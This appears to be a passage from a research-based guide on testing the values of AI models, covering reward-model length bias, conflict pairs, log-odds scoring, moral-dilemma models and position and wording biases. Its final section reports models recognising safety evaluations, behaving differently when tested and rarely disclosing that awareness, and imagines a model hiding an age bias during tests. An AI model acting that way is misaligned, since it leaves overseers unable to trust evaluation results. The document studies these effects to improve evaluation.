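where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 responses, $m_n$ is about 1.77, so the selected response is 0.79 standard deviations more confident than average. With 100 prompts, the sampling error would be only about 0.1.

In real responses, however, quality and confidence may go together. A reward model that scores only quality would then also select more confident responses. The evaluator can have people choose from the same sets for comparison. If people choose less confident responses than the model does, the model is giving confidence more weight than they do.

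*Reward Bias Substitution* used best-of-many selection to test a published correction for length bias. The correction fits a curve that predicts a reward model's scores from response length, then subtracts the curve from those scores. On ordinary prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, it nearly eliminated the bias as measured by the average strength of the correlation between length and score, which fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models.

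But that correlation pools responses to different prompts, while selection compares responses to the same prompt. These invented scores show how the two can differ:

| Prompt | Response | Words | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | Shorter | 100 | 1.0 |
| Simple question | Longer | 200 | 0.0 |
| Difficult question | Shorter | 300 | 1.5 |
| Difficult question | Longer | 400 | 0.5 |

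Across all four responses, the correlation between length and score is zero, but the reward model picks the shorter response to each question. Adding a point to the scores of both responses to the difficult question would change the pooled correlation without changing either choice, so the pooled correlation partly reflects score differences between questions, which don't affect the model's choices.

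Something similar happened with real reward models. After the correction, all four newer models favoured shorter answers among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers, the four newer ones more strongly than before. The correction also lowered the length-adjusted benchmark score of the selected AlpacaEval responses for two of the reward models and raised it for two others.

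A second correction did better. It estimates the direction of length bias inside the reward model by comparing long and short responses to the same prompt, then removes that direction. The correction moved the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts towards zero for all five models and improved the selected responses for four. Three of the study's five authors had helped to develop this method. They had not tuned the first correction for each reward model, but neither had the first correction's developers.

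Penalising one cue can also shift optimisation towards another. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model against a leading reward model, with and without a length penalty. The heavier of two penalties cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170. It also raised the model's stated confidence in its answers to trivia questions from 80% to 84%, while the share it answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at about their original levels.

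The researchers suggest that the penalty removed expressions of doubt, which reward models tend to score poorly anyway. They did not directly test whether the reward model's scores for confidence caused the change. The accuracy estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. Scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge did not fall, so the model probably had not lost knowledge in general.

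They also prove that no score calculated only on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere. The outcome depends on the responses the chat model writes after the correction, which the fixed set may not contain. They recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two chat models and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality.

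Evaluators can run the same kind of search on a model that predicts human choices. They could generate 10,000 hypothetical kidney patients with random attributes and have the model score them. They could then show people the 50 highest-scoring patients alongside 50 others. If the top 50 include many 18-year-olds who would gain only two years, and people rarely choose them, evaluators have found a conflict between the model's scores and people's choices to study. The random attributes should make sense together, since otherwise the search may only find descriptions that confuse everyone.

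### Adding reasons to the preferences

Another way to prevent these failures is to tell the model why people made their choices. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, did this with short explanations such as "avoids collisions" or "completes the task faster". Their method, ReCouPLe, represents both the explanation and the robot's behaviour as lists of numbers. The explanation defines a direction, which separates the behaviour into a part related to the stated reason and a part unrelated to it. If $e$ represents the behaviour and $u$ is a direction of length 1, the basic decomposition is

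$$e = (e \cdot u)\,u + e_\perp$$

The method trains the reward model to base its scores on the part along $u$ and give less weight to $e_\perp$, which contains the unrelated context. If every robot that avoided a collision in training also moved slowly, the comparisons alone could not show whether people wanted robots to avoid collisions or move slowly. The explanation "avoids collisions" would help the model learn the right preference, if the two are not too similar in the numerical representation.

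The same explanation can apply to many tasks, so the model can apply what it has learned about collisions to another task without new preferences. Compared with other methods, ReCouPLe raised the learned reward's accuracy by up to 1.5 times when the correlations in the data changed, and robots performed up to twice as well in new tasks. These are the largest gains, so evaluators may see smaller ones.

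Explanations help only if they are accurate and specific. "She is younger" could refer to youth itself or to life-years. If people give respectable reasons for choices they made on other grounds, the method will teach the model those respectable reasons. The evaluator therefore still needs conflict pairs to check which reason the model follows.

### Telling a wrong value from a lack of competence

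A model can also fail in a new setting because it does not understand the setting. For example, when given a surgeon's letter instead of a table of patients, it may pick the younger patient because it cannot work out from the letter how many years each patient would gain. A tester could mistake this for a preference for youth.

The pattern of errors helps separate these explanations. The table covers four invented models in the new setting, where people again choose the patient who gains more 88.1% of the time. The third column shows how often each model correctly answers the question "Which patient would gain more years?" on conflict pairs. The last column shows its accuracy after the evaluator adds a plain statement of the answer.

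| Model | Agreement pairs | Conflict pairs | Correct about who gains more | Conflict pairs with the answer stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses life-years and understands the letters | 88.1% | 88.1% | 100% | 88.1% |
| Uses life-years but misreads a quarter of the letters at random | 69.1% | 69.1% | 75% | 88.1% |
| Uses life-years but guesses them from age | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0% | 88.1% |
| Uses youth and understands the letters | 88.1% | 11.9% | 100% | 11.9% |

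Random misreading lowers accuracy equally on agreement and conflict pairs. But a model that guesses life-years from age makes the same choices as one that relies on youth, and only the question and the plain statement distinguish them. An evaluator who adds the statement should sometimes add one about age too, so that the model does not just choose whichever patient the extra sentence supports.

A reward model cannot answer questions, but an evaluator can give it a question as a prompt and check whether it scores the correct answer above the wrong one. With robots, the evaluator can score good behaviour directly. Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score robots trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, it gave these successful robots 124 points and gave 277 to the ones that moved the spoon behind the head. Training had therefore found behaviour that the learned reward scored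 more highly, so the fault was in the reward, not in the robots' ability to learn.

Evaluators can also teach a model the new format without teaching it the value, by training it on agreement pairs from the new setting. The ambiguous examples in the trading task served this purpose. But in that task, the value may have been harder to work out than the cue. The researchers widened the price gaps until models could reliably find the cheapest crew, while applying the Charter required several comparisons in the right order. If the value is much harder to work out than the cue in a conflict pair, a model may follow the cue because it failed at the harder calculation.

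Some of the results remain ambiguous for this reason. The researchers trained models on examples that demonstrated five of the Charter's seven rules for choosing a crew, while the other two appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air learned the five almost perfectly but followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read the documents. In another experiment, a model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

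When a test involves tools, refusing to do something harmful can look the same as being unable to do it. Google DeepMind's researchers had this problem when they trained Gemini on documents after it had already learned to chat. If the model took no harmful action, it might have declined to use a tool or forgotten how. Giving it a harmless task with the same tools would show which. They also found that Gemini could list the values they wanted before it reliably acted on them. Asking a model to state its values therefore tests what it knows, and evaluators still have to observe its choices.

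## Scoring the answers and checking the test on models with known values

Suppose an evaluator gives a model new pairs of kidney patients, and the model picks the patient who gains more years in 90% of agreement pairs and 60% of conflict pairs. A model that ignored age would score the same on both, so age affects this model's choices. But people pick the patient who gains more years in 90% of agreement pairs and 80% of conflict pairs, so age affects their choices too. To find out how much more the model relies on age, the evaluator has to turn these percentages into weights.

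### From percentages to weights

Running the Bradley–Terry rule backwards turns the probability of a choice, $p$, into its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the difference between the two options' scores. Let $p_a$ and $p_c$ be the shares of agreement and conflict pairs in which the model picks the patient who gains more. Youth adds to that patient's lead in an agreement pair and subtracts from it in a conflict pair:

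$$\ell_a = \ln\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} = w_L + w_Y, \qquad \ell_c = \ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = w_L - w_Y$$

Adding the two equations gives the weight on life-years, and subtracting them gives the weight on youth:

$$w_L = \frac{\ell_a + \ell_c}{2}, \qquad w_Y = \frac{\ell_a - \ell_c}{2}$$

| | Log-odds, agreement pairs | Log-odds, conflict pairs | Weight on life-years | Weight on youth | Youth's share of total weight |
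|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (90% and 60%) | 2.197 | 0.405 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 41% |
| People (90% and 80%) | 2.197 | 1.386 | 1.79 | 0.41 | 18% |

The cue carries 41% of the model's total weight and 18% of people's. These figures apply only to the gaps in the test items, 10 years of life and 30 years of age. With patients aged 30 and 35, youth would probably count for less, so the evaluator should compare the model with people on the same pairs rather than treat 41% as a fixed property of the model.

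The share is a better basis for comparison than the weights, because the weights also depend on how random the answers are, which a language model's temperature setting controls. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so the same model would pick the patient who gains more in 98.8% of agreement pairs and 69.2% of conflict pairs. Both weights would double, but youth's share would still be 41%. An evaluator who looked only at conflict pairs might think the model had improved.

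At a temperature of zero, a model may pick the same kind of patient every time, which makes the log-odds infinite. A common fix is to add half a choice to each count, so 50 out of 50 becomes 50.5 against 0.5, and the log-odds are 4.6. If the evaluator can read the model's probabilities, those are better to use than counts. With a reward model trained on the Bradley–Terry rule, the difference between two scores is already in log-odds, so the evaluator can average the differences over each kind of pair.

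The formulas assume additivity, meaning that youth adds the same amount to a patient's score however many life-years the patients would gain. This can be tested with pairs of patients who differ in only one attribute, but not with two percentages alone, because weights can be chosen to fit any two percentages exactly. If the model's weights are 1.30 for life-years and 0.90 for youth, it should pick the patient who gains more 78.6% of the time when only life-years differ, and the younger patient 71.0% of the time when only age differs.

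A model that uses youth only to break ties would fail this check. It might pick the patient who gains more in 88.1% of agreement pairs and 88.1% of conflict pairs, so the formula would give youth a weight of zero. Yet it would favour the younger patient whenever the gains were equal. No single weight describes such a model, so the evaluator should report the results for each kind of pair.

With more than two attributes, a logistic regression of the choices on the differences between the options in each attribute estimates all the weights at once. It assumes that the weight of one attribute doesn't depend on the levels of the others, unless the evaluator adds interaction terms.

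### How many pairs the test needs

The model's 60% and people's 80% on conflict pairs could differ by chance. The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each group is

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two percentages and $\bar p$ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where there is none to 5%, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 60% and 80%, the result is 81.2, so the evaluator needs about 82 independent conflict pairs per group. Telling 70% from 80% would take 294.

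Comparing the weights on youth takes more data, because each weight also depends on the agreement pairs, which have sampling error too. To tell 0.90 from 0.41 with the same power, the evaluator would need about 270 pairs of each kind per group. If the main question is whether the model and people resolve conflicts differently, the evaluator can use fewer pairs by comparing the conflict pairs directly and reporting the weights as estimates.

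Asking about one pair 82 times gives less information than asking about 82 different pairs. For example, a model's choices might depend on details such as the patients' illnesses, so that it always picks the patient who gains more in 60% of possible conflict pairs and always picks the younger patient in the other 40%. An evaluator who repeats a single pair will then find that the model picks the patient who gains more either 100% or 0% of the time. Asking about ten pairs 82 times each produces 820 answers. If those answers were independent, the standard error would be 1.7 percentage points, but it is actually 15.5 points, the same as if the evaluator had asked about each pair once.

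Most models are less consistent than this. If two answers to the same pair have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ pairs with $m$ answers each are worth about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.3, the 820 answers are worth about 32. Repeated answers do help to estimate the model's probability on each pair, but only new pairs can show whether the result holds more widely. The same applies to people. Eighty-two answers from one person reveal little about anyone else, so the human baseline needs many people as well as many pairs.

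In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) found this problem in published research on moral dilemmas. In two studies, people seemed to choose differently when they did another mental task at the same time, but the effect came largely from one dilemma. The analysis software apparently treated every answer as a separate observation, without accounting for differences between people and between dilemmas.

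### Separating two tendencies in moral dilemmas

In the dilemmas moral psychologists usually use, a harmful act would prevent a greater harm. Someone who approves of the act may care a lot about the outcome or may care little about doing harm, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, separated concern for the outcome from concern about doing harm with process dissociation, a technique from memory research. They call the tendency to choose the best outcome utilitarian and the tendency to reject harmful acts deontological.

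In experiments for *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020) asked people to judge ten dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver is about to hit a mother and child and can avoid them only by swerving into an old woman. This version is incongruent because the deontological and utilitarian tendencies favour different answers, as value and cue do in a conflict pair. In the congruent version, a group of children is standing where the old woman was, so both tendencies oppose swerving.

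Let $U$ be the probability that concern for the outcome decides the answer, and $D$ the probability that aversion to harm decides it when concern for the outcome does not. The method assumes that people accept the harm if neither tendency decides. The probability that someone rejects the harmful act is then

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{congruent}) = U + (1-U)D, \qquad P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent}) = (1-U)D$$

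Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $U$, and dividing the second by $1-U$ gives $D$:

$$U = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{congruent}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent}), \qquad D = \frac{P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent})}{1-U}$$

In *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020) gave nine of these pairs to 1,010 people, who rejected the harm in 76.1% of congruent dilemmas and 43.2% of incongruent ones. These averages give $U = 0.761 - 0.432 \approx 0.33$ and $D = 0.432/0.671 \approx 0.64$.

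Conway and Gawronski found that a second mental task lowered $U$ without changing $D$, while encouraging empathy raised $D$ without changing $U$. Counting how often people approved of the harmful act could not have separated these effects.

The method works less well for individuals. Kunnari and colleagues repeatedly split the dilemmas in half and compared each person's scores on the two halves. The estimated reliability was only 0.30 for $U$ and 0.33 for $D$, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent scores. One reason is that the dilemmas varied widely. Almost 74% of people accepted the harm in both versions of a dilemma about abortion, while 93% rejected it in both versions of another dilemma. An evaluator who wants to rank individual models should therefore check that two halves of the test rank them similarly.

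The kidney choices can be scored in the same way. Suppose the model decides by life-years with probability $v$, otherwise by youth with probability $y$, and guesses if neither decides. It then picks the patient who gains more with probability

$$p_a = v + (1-v)y + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-v)(1-y), \qquad p_c = v + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-v)(1-y)$$

The model's 90% and 60% give $v = 0.5$ and $y = 0.6$, so it decides by life-years in 50% of choices, decides by youth in 30%, and guesses in 20%. For people, the figures are 70%, 10% and 20%. This scoring also shows the model relying on youth more than people do. However, it is based on the assumption that at most one attribute decides each choice, whereas the log-odds weights are based on the assumption that both attributes contribute to every choice.

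It also depends on an assumed order. If youth came first, $y$ would be 0.3 and $v$ would be 0.71 for the same choices. The evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the share of each choice (50%, 30% and 20%).

### Adding a preference for inaction

In all the dilemmas used for process dissociation, the moral norm forbids acting, so a person who never wants to intervene would look strongly deontological. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model to separate sensitivity to moral norms ($N$) from a general preference for inaction ($I$). The model also measures sensitivity to consequences ($C$).

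The model requires four versions of each dilemma. In one set, a hospital director decides what to do about a student with a rare virus. In two versions, the director must decide whether to give her a medicine that would stop the virus from spreading but kill her, which a norm forbids. In the other two, the director must decide whether to take her out of quarantine to save her life, which a norm requires but which might spread the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to other people in one version and only gives them stomach cramps in the other, which changes whether acting has the better consequences.

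The table gives the model's formulas for the probability of acting. The last column gives results for 38 people in *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which used six such dilemmas.

| Norm | Consequences | Probability of acting | How often people acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids acting | Favour acting | $C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 38.2% |
| Forbids acting | Oppose acting | $(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 30.3% |
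| Requires acting | Favour acting | $C + (1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 72.3% |
| Requires acting | Oppose acting | $(1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 62.3% |

Better consequences raised the rate of acting by 7.8 points under one norm and 10.0 under the other. The average is 8.9 points, so $C$ is about 0.09. Changing the norm raised the rate by an average of 33.1 points. This equals $(1-C)N$, so $N$ is about 0.36. Solving for $I$ gives 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference either way. These estimates match those Lu and colleagues obtained with specialised software.

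Process dissociation uses only the first two rows, which give a $D$ of 0.67. In terms of the CNI model,

$$D = N + (1-N)I$$

so nearly half of this $D$ comes from inaction that has nothing to do with the norm.

The 38 people were a comparison group for 89 others with high scores on a test of internet addiction. The 89 chose the harmful act with better consequences more often, 54% of the time compared with 38%. In the CNI model, this difference comes mainly from weaker sensitivity to norms (0.20 compared with 0.36), since the difference in sensitivity to consequences was not significant. But Lu and colleagues used the software that Baron and Goodwin criticised, so the evidence may be weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

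Evaluators need the extra versions whenever a question has a default. Suppose a younger patient is due to receive a kidney, and the question is whether the surgeon should give it instead to an older patient who would gain more. A model biased against intervening will answer no, and so will a model biased towards younger patients. If the older patient is due to receive the kidney and the question is whether to give it to the younger one, the first model will still answer no, but the second will answer yes.

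### The dispute over the CNI model

Baron and Goodwin object that a preference for inaction is not separate from deontology, because "first, do no harm" is itself a deontological rule. They also argue that the four versions are not properly matched. Most people think the norm against killing is stronger than the norm to stop someone else from killing, so reversing the action also changes the strength of the norm.

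Baron and Goodwin's main evidence concerns dilemmas in which the norm and the consequences point the same way. In one of the original studies, about 30% of answers to these dilemmas went against both. Baron and Goodwin suspected that people had read the dilemmas differently from the researchers, so they asked 100 people which outcome was better and whether a moral rule favoured either option. In the two versions of the virus dilemma, 26% and 40% of answers went against both the norm and the consequences by the researchers' classification, compared with 7% and 9% by people's own. Some people had rejected the premise, for example by proposing to quarantine the student.

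The lower figures may be too low. People answered these questions after making their choice, and Baron and Goodwin found signs that some had adjusted their views of the rule or the outcome to fit that choice. Carelessness also contributed, since people who answered faster gave more answers that went against both considerations.

Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, reply that the model describes how answers change when the dilemma changes, not what people are thinking, so it doesn't matter whether people would describe the norm as the researchers do. They accept that a preference for inaction can be deontological and that some of their labels were misleading.

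Gawronski and Ng (2024) review later checks of the model in *Beyond Trolleyology*. An analysis of individual dilemmas supported all the original sets except one about paying a ransom, which the researchers now recommend leaving out. Baron and Goodwin had also objected that the model arbitrarily places consequences before norms, but the original results held when the researchers reversed the order. Baron and Goodwin were not persuaded, and in a second paper, *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (2021), they argue that traits such as psychopathy may affect how people interpret ambiguous dilemmas rather than how sensitive they are to norms or consequences.

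The reply works for a claim about how answers vary with the text. The claim that a model relies on a particular value is stronger, and it does depend on whether the items mean what they are supposed to mean. This is easier to ensure for items about kidney patients, which can state the years gained, than for items about a value such as helpfulness, which people have to judge.

### Testing the test on planted-value models

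Even with clear items and enough pairs, a test may not measure what the evaluator intended. One check is to run it on planted-value models, which the evaluator has trained to follow a known value or cue. The cheese models, which got their values from documents, were a loose example.

For the kidney test, a computer can generate two sets of choices. The first gives life-years a weight of 2 and ignores age, and the second gives youth a weight of 2 and ignores life-years. The evaluator trains a copy of the same base model on each set. Half of the training pairs that differ in both attributes should be conflict pairs, so that each copy learns the intended rule. The evaluator confirms that each copy learned its rule by testing it on new pairs in the training format, then gives both copies the actual test. The table shows invented results, including those for a third copy trained on equal weights.

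| Planted weights (life-years, youth) | Agreement pairs | Conflict pairs | Estimated weight on life-years | Estimated weight on youth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 88% | 87% | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 and 2 | 88% | 13% | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| 1 and 1 | 88% | 52% | 1.04 | 0.96 |

This test separates the value from the cue and detects a mixture of the two. But the first two copies differ so much that fewer than ten conflict pairs would normally be enough to tell them apart. A test could pass this check and still fail to detect the difference between the original model and people, so the evaluator should also plant their estimated weights (1.30 and 0.90 in one copy, 1.79 and 0.41 in another).

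Suppose the test uses stories, and the copy trained only on life-years picks the patient who gains more in 90% of agreement pairs and 60% of conflict pairs. The original model had the same results, but this copy ignored age in the training format. The stories may make the older patient's gain harder to find, in which case the 41% weight on youth comes from the test. Or the copy may have returned to the base model's preferences when the format changed. Asking the copy which patient would gain more and giving the stories to the base model would help distinguish these explanations.

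### Recovering randomly chosen weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted weights on a larger scale to test whether language models can describe how they make decisions. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, including size and ceiling height. They gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data never stated the weights.

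To recover the weights, the researchers had each model make 50 new choices for each character and fitted a logistic regression. Its inputs were the differences between the options, scaled by the range of each attribute:

$$d_i = \frac{a_i - b_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

The planted and recovered weights correlated at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. This is good evidence that choices can reveal how a model weighs attributes, even with five attributes and no prior knowledge of its preferences.

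The correlations could be below 1 because the models learned the weights imperfectly or because 50 choices are too few to estimate five weights precisely. An evaluator can separate these causes by running the same regression on the choices that the planted weights would produce. If the estimated weights still correlate with the planted ones at only about 0.87, most of the error comes from the test.

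Correlation also ignores scale, so it would be just as high if every recovered weight were twice as large. That suits this experiment because the characters always chose the higher-scoring option, so only the relative sizes of the weights could be inferred from their choices. In the kidney test, where the planted choices are probabilistic, the evaluator can also check that a planted weight of 2 is recovered as about 2.

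Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, in new conversations that did not show their earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the recovered ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the models without fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like can't explain the result. Errors in the recovered weights would lower these correlations, so the reports may be somewhat more accurate than they appear.

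Further training made the reports more accurate. The researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The correlations also rose on 100 new types of decision for which nobody had planted any weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

These are close to the correlations of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found when people reported how they chose homes. The researchers don't claim that the models examined their own workings, since learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them correctly. An evaluator can easily use a model's report to find attributes worth testing, but the report can't replace testing the model's choices, as the results from the models that assigned crews to trading voyages showed.

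## Ways a test can give the wrong answer

A test that recovers planted weights can still give the wrong answer about the original model. Training on thousands of kidney choices teaches the copies with planted weights to base their answers on the patients' details. A chat model without that training may pick whichever patient comes first, recognise the question as a test, or repeat an answer from a philosophy textbook. If the evaluator asks for its reasons, the model may give ones that did not affect its choice.

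### Order and labels

Takemoto's Moral Machine results for Llama 2 depended heavily on the labels of the options. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment with 50,000 scenarios and got almost identical AMCEs. When they changed only the option labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the preferences reversed. With the new labels, the model almost always picked (B) or gave no valid answer.

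A model that always picks option B can appear to have moral preferences if the attributes are unevenly spread between the two positions, as they were in Takemoto's data. For example, if the younger patient is option B in 60% of kidney pairs, a model that always answers B picks the younger patient 60% of the time and the older one 40%, which looks like a 20-point preference for youth. If new labels make the model always answer A, the apparent preference for youth becomes −20 points. When Oh and Demberg balanced the data, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several attributes.

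The labels mattered much less in scenarios without a dilemma, where accuracy stayed high whatever the wording. Presentation probably influences choices most when the considerations are closely balanced, so conflict pairs are especially vulnerable to it.

An evaluator can detect position bias by showing every pair in both orders and counting how often the winner changes. Yazan (2026) did this in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asking four recent models which of two qualities, such as honesty and pride, a future update should improve. Each model judged 496 pairs in both orders under eight wordings, giving 31,744 answers in total. In the table, a position bias of 0 means position made no difference, and 1 means the model always picked the same position.

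| Model | Position bias | Pairs in which the winner changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.07 | 18.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.11 | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.36 | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.45 | 46.2% |

The two columns help separate position bias from indecision. Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's changes seem to have favoured the same position. GPT-5.6 Terra's changes went in both directions, as they would if it had no firm preference between some of the qualities.

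When the two orders gave different winners, Yazan counted the pair as a tie. This stops position from creating a false winner, but it pulls every result towards 50%. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds that a model picks the patient who gains more when position has no effect, and let $b$ be the advantage of coming first. Then

$$P(\text{picked when first}) = \sigma(\ell + b), \qquad P(\text{picked when second}) = \sigma(\ell - b)$$

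In the last kidney example, people picked the patient who gained more in 80% of conflict pairs, so the log-odds $\ell$ were 1.386. A model with the same $\ell$ and a position advantage $b$ of 2 would pick that patient 96.7% of the time when the patient is listed first and 35.1% when listed second. The average is 66%, which an evaluator could mistake for a greater reliance on youth. Averaging the log-odds for the two orders instead cancels $b$ and recovers the 80%.

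Evaluators need to show the options in both orders, because no standard correction can replace this. In *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), the order significantly affected the choices of all 18 model configurations that gave enough usable answers. Ten leaned towards option A and eight away from it.

### Yes-or-no questions and other formats

Showing options in both orders does not help when the question asks for a yes or a no about a single option. The first study in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the greater good. Others set the best outcome against a moral rule, and in these the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

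In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues also varied the wording so that "no" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Most of the models leaned towards "no" either way, so their advice changed with the wording. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, names GPT-4o as an exception. A third study, with 491 people, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. People did not lean towards yes or no, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

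If a kidney is due to go to the younger of two patients, an evaluator could ask "Should the surgeon give it to the older patient instead?" or "Should the surgeon let the younger patient keep it?" A model biased against intervening will tend to answer no to the first question and yes to the second. A model biased towards answering "no" will tend to answer no to both, which is contradictory. If it answers yes to each question 30% of the time, its answers favour moving the kidney 30% of the time under the first wording and 70% under the second. The log-odds of these two rates average to zero, so the model has no preference between the patients. An evaluator who used only the first wording would wrongly conclude that it strongly favoured the younger one.

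A human baseline would make this mistake more convincing. People answer both wordings consistently, so the gap between people and the model would look like a difference in values.

A fourth study compared models with and without fine-tuning and traced the biases to the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot. Testing a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can therefore show whether fine-tuning introduced a wording effect, but the evaluator still needs to test both wordings to measure the effect.

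Refusals can also distort the results. In Oh and Demberg's replication, about 20% of Llama 2's replies named neither case, often because the model said it could not choose between people's deaths. The researchers thought this was a good response in principle, but it doesn't count towards an AMCE. If a model refuses more often on conflict pairs, the remaining answers may come from the easiest of those pairs. The evaluator should report refusals separately for each kind of pair.

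Even a well-balanced choice task may not predict what a model does in another format. Chetvergov and colleagues had models rate responses one at a time, choose between them and write their own answers to the same situations. For each format, they ranked ten broad values by how strongly the models expressed them. The median correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, but only 0.50 for choices and written answers. Some of the difference between choices and written answers may come from the software that inferred values from the text. Still, an evaluator who wants to know how a model will write advice should test written advice as well.

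### When a model recognises the test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without behaving differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this distinction and uses "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model thinks it is being tested.

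In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. According to the post, Anthropic gives little idea of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gives some evidence on direction from other models: removing awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. A model that recognises a safety test may therefore look safer than it is.

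The implications for simple choice tasks are more limited. A table of two patients followed by "Answer A or B" is obviously artificial, so a capable chat model will often recognise it as a test. Recognising the test distorts the result only if the model can guess which answer will look good and would choose differently elsewhere. That answer is usually clear when a test offers a chance to cause harm, but less clear when the model must choose between two kidney patients. Still, a model could easily guess that favouring the young looks like discrimination, and give age little weight in the test but use it to sort a real waiting list. The 96% figure does not measure how often this happens.

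A model that doesn't mention the test may still have recognized it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

A better check is to present the same conflict pairs both as an obvious test and as ordinary work, such as a request to tidy a hospital's spreadsheet and rank the patients. If youth has 15% of the total weight in the test and 40% in the spreadsheet task, the difference may arise because the model recognizes the test. It could also arise because the spreadsheet is harder to read, so the evaluator should check that the model can find the life-years in both. Adding a sentence to the spreadsheet task that identifies it as a test would then help isolate the effect of recognition. Planted-value models are little help here, because training a copy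 to follow youth does not also train it to hide this during tests.

Reward models are probably less vulnerable, because they are trained to score other people's responses accurately, and that training doesn't obviously reward looking good to an evaluator.

### Familiar dilemmas

The training data of language models includes many of the dilemmas that psychologists use, along with commentary on the answers. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it. They distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the morally relevant considerations). A model that has learned a surface cue can give appropriate answers without moral competence.

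Joshua May and his co-authors propose both adversarial tests, designed to make an imitation fail, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. May told UAB Reporter (2026) that the questions should be ones models have not seen. Evaluators should also be able to substitute details into each question, some morally relevant and others not. For example, a model should judge deceiving a spouse to be more acceptable if it is part of planning a surprise party, but should not change its judgement if the deception happens on a Monday.

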